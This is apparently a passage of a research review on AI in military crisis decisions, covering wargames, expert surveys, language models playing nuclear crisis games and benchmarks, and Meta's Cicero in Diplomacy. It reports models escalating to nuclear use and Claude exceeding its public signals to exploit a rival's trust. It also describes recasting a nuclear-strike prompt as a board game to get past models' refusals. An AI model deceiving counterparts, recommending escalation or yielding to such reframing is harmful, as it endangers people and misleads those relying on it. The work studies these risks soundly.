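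The players' conversations may be the most useful part of the exercise, since a military planner could use the points they raised whatever the statistical results. Both groups wanted more reconnaissance of the region, and both saw that Purple's warning software might mistake it for preparation to attack. CSIS thinks software trained on past events would be slow to predict war, because most increases in reconnaissance have not led to one. This could also make the software miss a real attack. Some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old information, which might make Purple more dangerous. Players also hesitated to hit data centres, since these often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications.

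### Intelligence from a machine and accidents by a machine

Survey experiments can involve many more people than crisis games, though they ask much less of each one. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, ran two on American national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. In a scenario where a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, they thought the accident deserved retaliation more if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

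Reluctance to act on a machine's analysis could have two causes, and the earlier threshold calculation helps to separate them. A leader who sets the harm from a false alarm, C, at 1 and the harm from a missed attack, L, at 1.5 should act only when the probability of attack is above 0.4. If software estimates the probability at 0.45, this leader should act. A leader who distrusts software might lower the estimate to 0.35 and wait. Another might accept the 0.45 but think that a war started by a machine's mistake would be harder to justify than one started by a person's. Raising C to 1.3 for that reason lifts the threshold to about 0.46, so this leader waits too. A record of accurate forecasts would reassure the first leader but make little difference to the second.

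Whether such restraint is wise depends on whether the intelligence is correct, which a survey about an imaginary crisis cannot show. People can also show this restraint only if they know that a machine did the analysis, and the officers who received the false report about the Chinese ship apparently did not know. Labelling machine-analysed reports would do harm, though, if it made officials slower to believe a true warning.

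The result about accidents suggests that governments may not be able to calm an incident by blaming the software. These experts leaned towards judging a malfunction more harshly than a bad decision, even though nobody intends the deaths a malfunction causes. They may have blamed the rival for fielding an unreliable weapon, or doubted that it could prevent another accident. In *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, a Cato Institute talk about the research, Lin-Greenberg emphasises perception, since theories of how states behave often rest on what leaders believe about a rival. A weapon with the same accident rate as a human crew could still make a crisis worse if the other side judged its accidents more harshly.

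### Officials facing AI in a simulated attack

Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, also found hesitation among security professionals in a simulated crisis. The study compared their responses when AI was absent, when it was a limited aid to human analysts, and when it visibly shaped important events. They became wary of overstepping and reluctant to act assertively only when AI was shaping events, and how strongly they reacted depended on their training. The article describes the participants as decision-makers from across the United States, but Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, where Whyte teaches homeland security, reports almost 700 American and European participants.

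Agencies train people not to hesitate when a situation is unclear, so the finding suggests that an attacker could gain time by making the use of AI obvious. But an official who cannot tell whether anyone still controls an attack has good reason to pause before blaming a foreign government. The same pause would be harmful if a power grid were failing and the official had to decide whether to disconnect it.

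A small group of participants believed that AI could eventually replace their profession entirely. According to the VCU Wilder School, they responded recklessly to the AI-based threat, accepting risks and pressing ahead. Education led other participants to make more prudent choices but had much less effect on this group. Whyte calls this the "Great Machine" problem, by analogy with the discredited idea that a few great men make history.

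Whyte recorded these beliefs and did not assign them, so they may not have caused the recklessness. People who expect a machine to take over their job may also be bolder in general, or less attached to the rules of the profession. If the beliefs did cause it, a course that simply tells officials how powerful AI is could make them more reckless. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the people who relied most on AI had only a modest background in it, which raises a similar worry.

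### Threats that a computer would carry out

In theory, a government can make a nuclear threat more believable by giving a machine the power to carry it out. Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz tested this on British voters and politicians in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Their scenario described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected NATO's attack. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

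Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should defy it. The table compares responses to the automated threat with responses to the one that Putin controlled.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance of a launch if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher | higher | about 39% for both |
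| Support for defying the threat | lower | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

In the first sample, 20 percent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the threat under Putin's control. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported military action. The automated version in 2023 included a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it for the later samples because a real system might include an override. The public's support for defiance then no longer differed clearly between the two threats. That would fit the theory that a delegated threat works only if nobody can overrule the machine, but one weaker result is not good evidence that removing the sentence caused the change.

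The MPs found the automated threat no more believable but were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge. Such uncertainty should not affect someone who compares average harms, because an MP who is confident that the chance of a launch is 39 percent faces the same average risk as one who thinks it is equally likely to be 8 or 70 percent. People often dislike not knowing the odds, however, and may give something up to avoid it. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that MPs may have thought an unprecedented automated system would make backing down easier to explain to voters.

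Nine percentage points among 117 MPs is about ten people, so this result should be replicated before it informs policy. The public samples are not a reliable substitute for the MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites usually responded in the same way as the public, but they also cite research that found large gaps between the two groups in support for using nuclear weapons. In their own study, MPs and the public disagreed on the main question, which was whether automation made the threat more believable.

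In the scenario, Russia also did not have to prove that the machine existed and was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think rivals could learn something about this from spies, intercepted messages and a leader's public statements, and that even a moderate chance that the system is real might influence a target. They call the effects they found meaningful but modest. The effects would probably be even smaller in a real crisis, since no intelligence agency would be as certain as the one in the scenario.

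### What professionals say they want

More recently, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed American practitioners directly, without taking them through a crisis. Their report, *AI and the Future of National Security*, covers 111 people surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between April and July 2026. Of these, 87 percent had worked in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Ninety-six percent of respondents said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent said that AI should not control nuclear command systems on its own. Support for human control was lower when the stakes were lower. Seventy percent wanted to bar AI from starting military action that could lead to escalation between states, and 56 percent opposed lethal autonomy without human authorisation.

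Fifty-four percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7 percent expected it to reduce the risk, and 27 percent were unsure. Most of the rest said it would depend on factors such as how states used AI and which country was ahead. These answers do not contradict the results of the CSIS game, because its players never compared a rival with AI to one without it.

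The sample is not representative. The organisers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks and offered $150 for a completed survey. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to reply, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. These biases could easily affect the 54 percent figure. They are less likely to explain the near-unanimity about nuclear weapons, because people who are enthusiastic about AI can hold that view too.

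The requirement that a human make the decision, which 96 percent of the respondents supported, also allows a lot of machine influence. A president who orders a launch because software reports incoming missiles has still made the decision. The survey asked more generally whether operators could detect and correct an AI agent that had gone beyond its limits. Of the respondents, 48 percent said it would depend entirely on how the system was built, and 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible.

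Their greatest military worry, which 62 percent put among their top three concerns, was that AI would speed up operations beyond what human command could handle. None of the experiments above varied the speed at which people had to decide.

### Restraint in some cases and retaliation in others

Professionals were more cautious in some scenarios involving AI and more aggressive in others. Experts held back when software had analysed the intelligence, and most of Whyte's participants did so when AI was shaping events. Some MPs were more willing to give in to an automated nuclear threat. But experts were more inclined to retaliate for an accident involving AI, and the CSIS players acted more aggressively when they knew less about Purple's systems.

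One possible explanation is that doubts about a machine restrain people while they can still avoid violence, but harden their position once their own side has been attacked. In the accident scenario American troops were already dead, and in the third round of the game Purple had already bombed Green's airfields. This is a guess based on a few results from very different scenarios. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by describing the same AI system to two groups, one before the first deaths in a scenario and one after. If the explanation is right, an AI malfunction would be most dangerous just after a crisis turned violent, when both sides would be least inclined to accept that it was an accident.

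### What a game can show that a survey cannot

Most survey questions offer a fixed list of answers, though some surveys also invite written comments, and respondents usually answer alone. Players in a game can discuss the crisis with each other and raise problems nobody had anticipated, such as the danger of making a rival's software worse by cutting off its information. They also have to deal with the consequences of their earlier choices in the next round. One argument for games, made in War on the Rocks, is that players bring beliefs and attitudes to risk that may never come out in an interview. When a game is played only once or twice, how and why the players reach a decision can be as valuable as the decision itself.

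A larger game can combine some of these advantages with the sample size of a survey. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a game about cyber and nuclear weapons with 580 players. Many players who could attack the other side's nuclear command system through a software flaw did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The game provides little direct evidence about AI, but it is large enough to show rare choices that a game with 29 players could easily miss.

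Neither crisis games nor surveys reproduce the fear of a real crisis. Players know that nobody will die, and survey respondents can recommend defying a nuclear threat without facing the consequences. Researchers cannot simply correct for this, because fear might make a leader either back down or fire first. Games can also make people bolder than they would otherwise be, since a player who escalates gets to find out what happens next.

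The games and surveys also leave out politics. A player who picks a naval deployment from a menu gets it, whereas a president has to deal with allies, lawyers, legislators and generals who may refuse, leak or delay. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which Israeli legislators were more willing to use force when the public supported it. The MPs who answered the questionnaire may have thought about how they would justify a retreat, but they did not have to justify one to voters.

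The evidence also dates quickly. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg published in 2022, and the CSIS game took place in 2023, when few officials had used capable AI in their work. Most of the practitioners surveyed in 2026 used AI tools several times a week. In the Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz said that AI in nuclear command could be destabilising at first and become more stabilising as people learned its capabilities and limits. The players in 2023 had to imagine how Purple's software might behave, but researchers can now have a language model play Purple and observe what it does.

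## Tests of language models as leaders and advisers in a crisis

Unlike the scripted rival in the CSIS game, a language model can respond to what the other side does, and researchers can run the same crisis many times cheaply. Most researchers who have tried this had models play every side to learn how the models behave when war is an option.

### The first tests

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, a single model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from opening peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action from −2 for conciliatory steps to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in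 ways that were hard to predict. The countries tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons.

GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, escalated the most. In that training, people score a model's answers and the developer rewards the preferred ones. Its explanation for one choice was "We have it! Let's use it", according to Tangermann's *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes*. Governments are unlikely to choose such an unfinished model as an adviser, but the finished models also escalated.

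Max Lamparth, who had worked on that study, and another group of colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts. The experts and players simulated by the models separately went through the same two-move crisis in the Taiwan Strait, with no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly when the researchers altered the scenario. Few later tests have compared models with people in this way.

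### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer game than the previous two, which gave players little chance to build a reputation and exploit it. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran 21 games between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. The players led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more warheads and the other with a much larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and reports of an imminent first strike. Over 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

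On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including how credible its rival was and how good its own forecasts were. It then predicted the rival's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal, and explained how the action fitted its forecast. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne numbered them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Any nuclear-level action, even an alert, had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the player responsible knew that it was an accident.

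| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |

The wins don't include games in which a model played itself. By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, the kind aimed at cities. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of the first-strike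 scenario. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident made a lesser step more severe.

The 95 percent figure may be slightly high. It seems to include every action numbered 450 or above, and two of those, 850 and 950, are threats. Payne mentions three occasions when a player apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if these were in three different games, and nobody used a weapon later in any of them, the share would still be 17 of 21 games, or 81 percent.

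Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, including accommodation, withdrawal and a ceasefire proposal, and no model used any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action they took was to return all their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. They were willing to fight less hard but never gave up anything they had held at the start. Nuclear moves seldom made a rival back off. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of all nuclear-level actions and after 18 percent of those numbered 450 or above. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Payne's own popular essay both give the 25 percent figure as the response to nuclear use, although it also covers nuclear alerts.

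### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns in the scenario, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of its deadline games. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75 percent of its deadline games. In the open-ended games it signalled restraint and acted accordingly, and its rivals learned that they could safely push it back. Under a deadline, the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening cities and preparing to strike them).

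In one game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 behaved fairly mildly for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, which an accident turned into an all-out attack. Gemini had just predicted a conventional offensive, partly because GPT-5.2 had a record of threatening more than it carried out. The officer in the fictional ARGUS scene faced the same problem of judging a system by its record, since that system had been right all week.

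The reversal rests on few games. If deadlines made no difference, Claude's wins would be split this unevenly, in this direction, about 3% of the time, and the same is true of GPT-5.2's. The two results are not independent, because three of Claude's four losses in games with deadlines were to GPT-5.2.

Payne also concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effect of time cannot be fully separated from the effect of the scenario, and the scenarios differed a lot. The first-strike briefing told players that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations", and the regime-survival briefing said that all options must be considered. A model that followed those instructions would escalate with or without a deadline.

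A deadline in a game also rules out later retaliation, so a nuclear strike on the last turn could win the territory without further consequences. Half the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit. A leader who attacks on the last day of a real ultimatum still has to face the consequences afterward. In a simpler repeated game, described in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models that knew when the game would end were also more likely to attack each other simultaneously.

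### Signals that did not match actions

At the lower levels of conflict, Claude's action matched its signal 84 percent of the time. In the middle range, which includes most nuclear threats and the first tactical strikes, it went further than it had signalled 70 percent of the time, and at the highest levels 60 percent. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, and quotes reasoning in which Claude planned to take advantage of its rival's expectations. Gemini's actions departed from its signals at every level, sometimes going further and sometimes less far, and it described its unpredictability as an asset. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, but often did not carry them out.

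It is less clear how much these signals could deceive anyone. Payne describes them in one appendix as a channel of communication within each turn, but writes in another that a player saw its rival's signal only on the following turn, together with the rival's actual action. If the second description is right, a false signal could not mislead a rival about the move it accompanied. It could only affect the player's reputation, and a player that kept exceeding its signals would visibly damage that reputation. The model's reasoning may still show an intention to deceive, but the game would be a poor test of whether the deception worked.

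### Whether the rules produced the escalation

The player who took the more severe action usually gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. The game was therefore designed so that concessions lost territory. Nuclear fighting wore down both armies, but deaths did not count towards the result. The models did not see the numbers, but they saw how the territory had moved after every turn and could learn from it.

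The rules also left out most of what makes peace attractive in Fearon's model of bargaining. One side's gain was always the other's loss. A player could surrender or stop fighting, but the two sides had no way to agree on a division and stop, and no settlement that both would prefer to carrying on. A lack of concessions in such a game is weak evidence that a model would refuse to make them in talks where both sides could gain.

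League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found almost by accident that goals matter. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, through a border crisis, and expected the kind of escalation that Payne had found. The players avoided war, with only some nuclear demonstrations. When they gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, without the demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

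League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could describe their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. But the comparison between their second and third versions is informative, because the objective changed while the models and the crisis stayed the same. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a similar effect in a game about American pressure over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the scenario stressed coercion, although the increase for Claude Opus 4.7, the least escalatory, was tiny.

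In the repeated game mentioned above, however, letting the players send public messages reduced the share of games that ended in conflict to 42.5 percent. Payne's players could also make public statements, but they had less reason to reassure each other because only one of them could win.

### Hundreds of questions instead of one game

In 2025 CSIS published a foreign policy benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. According to its technical paper, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), the commercial models were tested in December 2024. Seven models answered questions based on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. A small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 recommended escalation far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical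 Foreign Policy Decisions*, every model was more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. The models also strongly favoured cooperation, especially for the United States and Britain.

A successor study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight newer models on nuclear policy. The models gave about 380,000 answers to 9,514 questions built from 151 scenarios. Seventy-six scenarios concerned a nuclear-armed state in a crisis, and the model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Recommendations to threaten nuclear use were much more common, ranging from about 8 percent of answers for the most restrained models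 to 22 percent for GLM, a Chinese model.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike most often to North Korea, in 31 percent of answers, and least often to the United States, in 10 percent. This can be compatible with the 2025 result, although it looks like the opposite, because a sensible adviser might tell a country with a powerful navy to use it and a country with a weak one to rely on its warheads. Jensen and colleagues accept that some of the differences may be strategically appropriate, but their design provides no way to identify which.

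They also asked each question five times, with the answers in a different order. All five replies agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some replies but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and officials in three agencies each ask it the same question once, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one of them will get that recommendation. That official may take it for the model's usual answer. Asking many times would reveal the disagreement and costs almost nothing.

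Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers of the eight models on crisis questions, but it also recommended nuclear use slightly more often than the others.

### One model, very different answers

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these tests. One of them, from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), asked nine models to advise the only nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over a resource. A launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilians. Touchent presented the contest as a board game because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

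| Test | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons or advised doing so |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | 93–100% of answers |

GPT-5.2's results vary so widely that it makes little sense to ask how warlike it is in general. It used nuclear weapons when a game's rules made them the way to win and left out the harmful consequences, but it hardly ever advised using them when a benchmark question described a crisis and asked what a state should do. The benchmark questions are closer to what an official might type, but an official could also ask for the quickest way to win, or call a real crisis a game, and get advice to use nuclear weapons.

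In Touchent's main result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a version of the contest that its side was already winning, and it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English therefore had a large effect itself, since the launch rate without it was 40 percent. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often brought up the moral cost, which the prompt had not mentioned. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language. Even so, two allies who consulted the same model about the same crisis, each in its own language, might receive different advice.

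### What drives advice to intervene

Games vary too many things at once to show which facts affect a model's decisions. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) instead varied seven facts in short descriptions of a possible military intervention. The five scenarios resembled wars of this century, including an invasion to remove weapons of mass destruction and the defence of a self-governing island. Each fact had a high and a low value, which gave 128 combinations per scenario. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, received every version 100 times and rated its willingness to invade from 0 to 100 each time.

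The average rating was 35, and about a fifth of the ratings were above 50. Public support at home of 65 percent instead of 25 added 26 points. A chance of quick victory of at least 70 percent instead of at most 30 added 23. International condemnation, military deaths, civilian deaths and economic damage each lowered the rating by roughly 5 to 10 points. Civilian deaths had the smallest effect, which Chupilkin finds concerning.

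The comparison understates the relative weight the model gave to civilian deaths, though, because the high figure for deaths among the invader's troops was ten times the low one, while the high figure for civilian deaths was only twice the low one. A model that gave both equal weight would react less to the smaller change. The ranking therefore reflects Chupilkin's choice of figures as well as the model's priorities.

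The importance of domestic support is harder to justify. Leaders do consider it, but voters' approval of a war has little to do with whether the war is right or even winnable. An adviser that raises its recommendation by a quarter of the scale because a war is popular would add to the pressure already on the leader.

Four other models gave broadly similar weight to the seven facts, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated invasion lower when victory was likely. Their average ratings ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gap is larger than the effect of any fact in the scenarios, so a government that changed its supplier could unintentionally change the advice it receives about going to war.

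### A cheap remedy

Sensitivity to wording can also be useful. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated Rivera and colleagues' simulation. As a hard test, it used Mistral-7B, a small model whose developer had done little to train it against harmful answers, and it made two changes that any user could make.

Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Changing the prompt also lowered the score. Asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 percent, to 2.76. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut it by 28 percent, and a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent. With the de-escalation prompt, the share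 of simulations with nuclear attacks fell from about six in ten to none.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that much of the escalation came from default settings. The effect of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, may partly reflect the scoring, since a single random nuclear attack adds 60 points and the most conciliatory action subtracts only 2. Even so, lowering the temperature is useful because it makes such attacks less likely.

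The remedy depends on the wording of the prompt, and a ministry that wanted a harder line could write a sentence that raised the escalation score just as easily. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that the simulation does not measure whether countries achieve any aims other than limiting escalation. A model that gave in to every demand would therefore appear to perform very well.

### When caution is followed by an invasion

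GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's open-ended games raise the same difficulty, because its rivals treated its restraint as permission. A more vivid example is a 2024 exercise at George Mason University in which a council of AI systems and a council of people each handled a crisis with China. China invaded after the AI council acted cautiously, but retreated after the human council acted more aggressively.

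One run with each council cannot show that the machines were too timid. If China's choice did not depend on either council and was equally likely to go either way, this pair of outcomes would occur one time in four. The outcome also depended on who decided China's moves, and another player might have answered the same aggression with an attack. The exercise does show that a low escalation score is not the same as a good result, which is a reason to be careful with every test that treats restraint as success. Finding out whether caution invites attack would take many runs, with the councils facing the same opponents.

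### Models that have since been replaced

As Payne expected, newer versions have superseded the three models in the tournament. The models in the 2024 studies and the 2025 benchmark are older still. Results for one version do not reliably carry over to the next. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of Payne's games, Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, and Sonnet 4.6 launched in most of Touchent's English runs when it was not already winning. The tests differ too much for these results to show a trend.

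Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's tournament with models from late 2026. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test by the writer Fitoussi (2026), comes closest. In one scenario, an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 of the player's civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Fitoussi changed only the enemy's nationality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fired in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 13 when they were French, 21 when they came from an invented country, and 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. It fired in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, and never when it played China against the United States.

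Fitoussi found no such pattern in the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and a weaker one in Claude Haiku 5.5. The other four models, from different companies, fired most of the time whatever the nationality. Fitoussi's blog post is not a careful experiment, but a difference between 0 and 27 out of 32 is far too large to be chance. Many earlier tests used invented countries, which would have hidden such a difference.

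### The objection that this is not wargaming

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at Berkeley, argue that much of the commentary on Payne's results is mistaken about what wargames are for. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgment under pressure, so they think games between models provide data about models but little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They would rather use language models to write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond and analyse the transcripts afterwards, while people make the decisions.

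They also attribute the escalation to the models' training texts. Models learn about nuclear crises from published writing, and the classic works are about threats, resolve and deterrence. In public, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they keep their doubts private. Much less has been published about how to accept a defeat. This explanation fits the finding that models readily recommend nuclear threats. It fits less well with the near absence of nuclear use in the benchmark and the peaceful games that League and Dawson ran, since the models in those tests had learned from the same texts. Perhaps the training texts supply the possible moves, and the goal and rules of each test determine which ones a model picks.

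Payne accepts part of the objection, calling the scenarios deliberately artificial and writing of large language models, "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". Payne still considers the simulations worth running for three purposes: exploring crises cheaply, refining theories of strategy, and preparing for governments' growing use of AI. The first purpose depends on knowing where models reason as people do and where they do not. Finding this out requires people to play the same games, as Lamparth's experts did, but neither Payne's tournament nor Jensen and colleagues' benchmark includes human players.

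The objection is weakest for the last purpose, because a ministry that plans to consult a model needs data about models. But how a model acts as a leader told to win is only indirect evidence of the advice it would give, and GPT-5.2's results show how much the two can differ. The tests also leave out the person being advised. The experiments with aircraft pictures suggest that people reject some bad advice and follow some of it, so nuclear threats in 20 percent of a model's answers could lead officials to make many more threats or no additional ones. To measure this effect, researchers would have to give officials a simulated crisis and a model's recommendation that they could ignore, then compare their decisions with those of officials who had no model.

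*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes an exercise about an Arctic crisis that the institute ran in November 2025. Defence attachés from NATO countries took part, and an off-the-shelf AI system played the opposing state. The institute wanted to find out whether the system could act credibly as a government with consistent goals. The attachés did not take advice from the system, so the exercise tested its usefulness only as an opponent in training and planning.

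## Experiments in which AI negotiates or mediates

The two sides in Payne's nuclear crises had no way to divide the territory and stop fighting. In most negotiation experiments, by contrast, the players can only talk, and they gain little or nothing unless they make a deal. The board game Diplomacy allows both talking and fighting. In 2022 an AI system first matched strong human players at the game, including its conversations.

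### Cicero

In Diplomacy, seven players lead the European powers just before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, and then everyone submits moves at the same time. One player's army can support another's, so players need allies, but they don't have to keep their promises.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, a program they built for Meta. A program can become very strong at chess by playing against itself, but one that learns Diplomacy this way picks up habits that don't fit what human allies expect. Cicero therefore had separate parts for planning and talking. The planner forecast the other players' moves from the board and the conversation so far. It assumed that each player would do something between what people usually do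 after such a conversation and what would serve that player best. A friendly message could change the forecast, but a promise changed it less if the speaker would gain by breaking it. The planner then picked Cicero's best move and the most useful move that its partner might plausibly make.

The team called this pair of moves an intent. A language model trained on about 40,000 human games containing 12.9 million messages then wrote a message to fit it. If the plan was to enter Bulgaria with a partner's help, for example, the message might ask the partner for support there. Filters then discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or told an opponent too much. The planner recalculated every time Cicero sent or received a message.

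To teach the model how words relate to moves, the team labelled each message in the old games with the moves it implied. The labels came from a program trained only on conversations in which the players seemed to be telling the truth. As a result, Cicero's messages described what it intended to do when it sent them, which made it largely honest. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which includes the observations of an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, describes this honesty as a strategic choice.

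Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know one of their opponents was a machine. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for the human players. An equal split among seven players would be 14.3 percent. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Each round of negotiation was limited to five minutes, which Bakhtin and colleagues think may have helped Cicero's occasional mistakes go unnoticed.

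### Whether the talking mattered

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether Cicero won by negotiating or by planning. They first ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. The most helpful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

They then ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them. Copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about one time in a hundred, so Cicero was clearly the stronger player.

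Players recorded their planned moves before the conversations started so the researchers could measure persuasion. The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the other player made the suggested move and had not already planned it. People's suggestions to other people were persuasive 21.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for Cicero's.

Cicero also seems to have kept its commitments more often than people did. It broke a commitment in 0.76 percent of its messages to people, compared with 1.5 percent for people's messages to each other. Only about half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were real, so these rates are rough. Yet people marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of other people's. By their own account, they also lied to Cicero more often, in 5.3 percent of their messages to it (273 of 5,151) compared with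 2.0 percent of their messages to each other (45 of 2,276).

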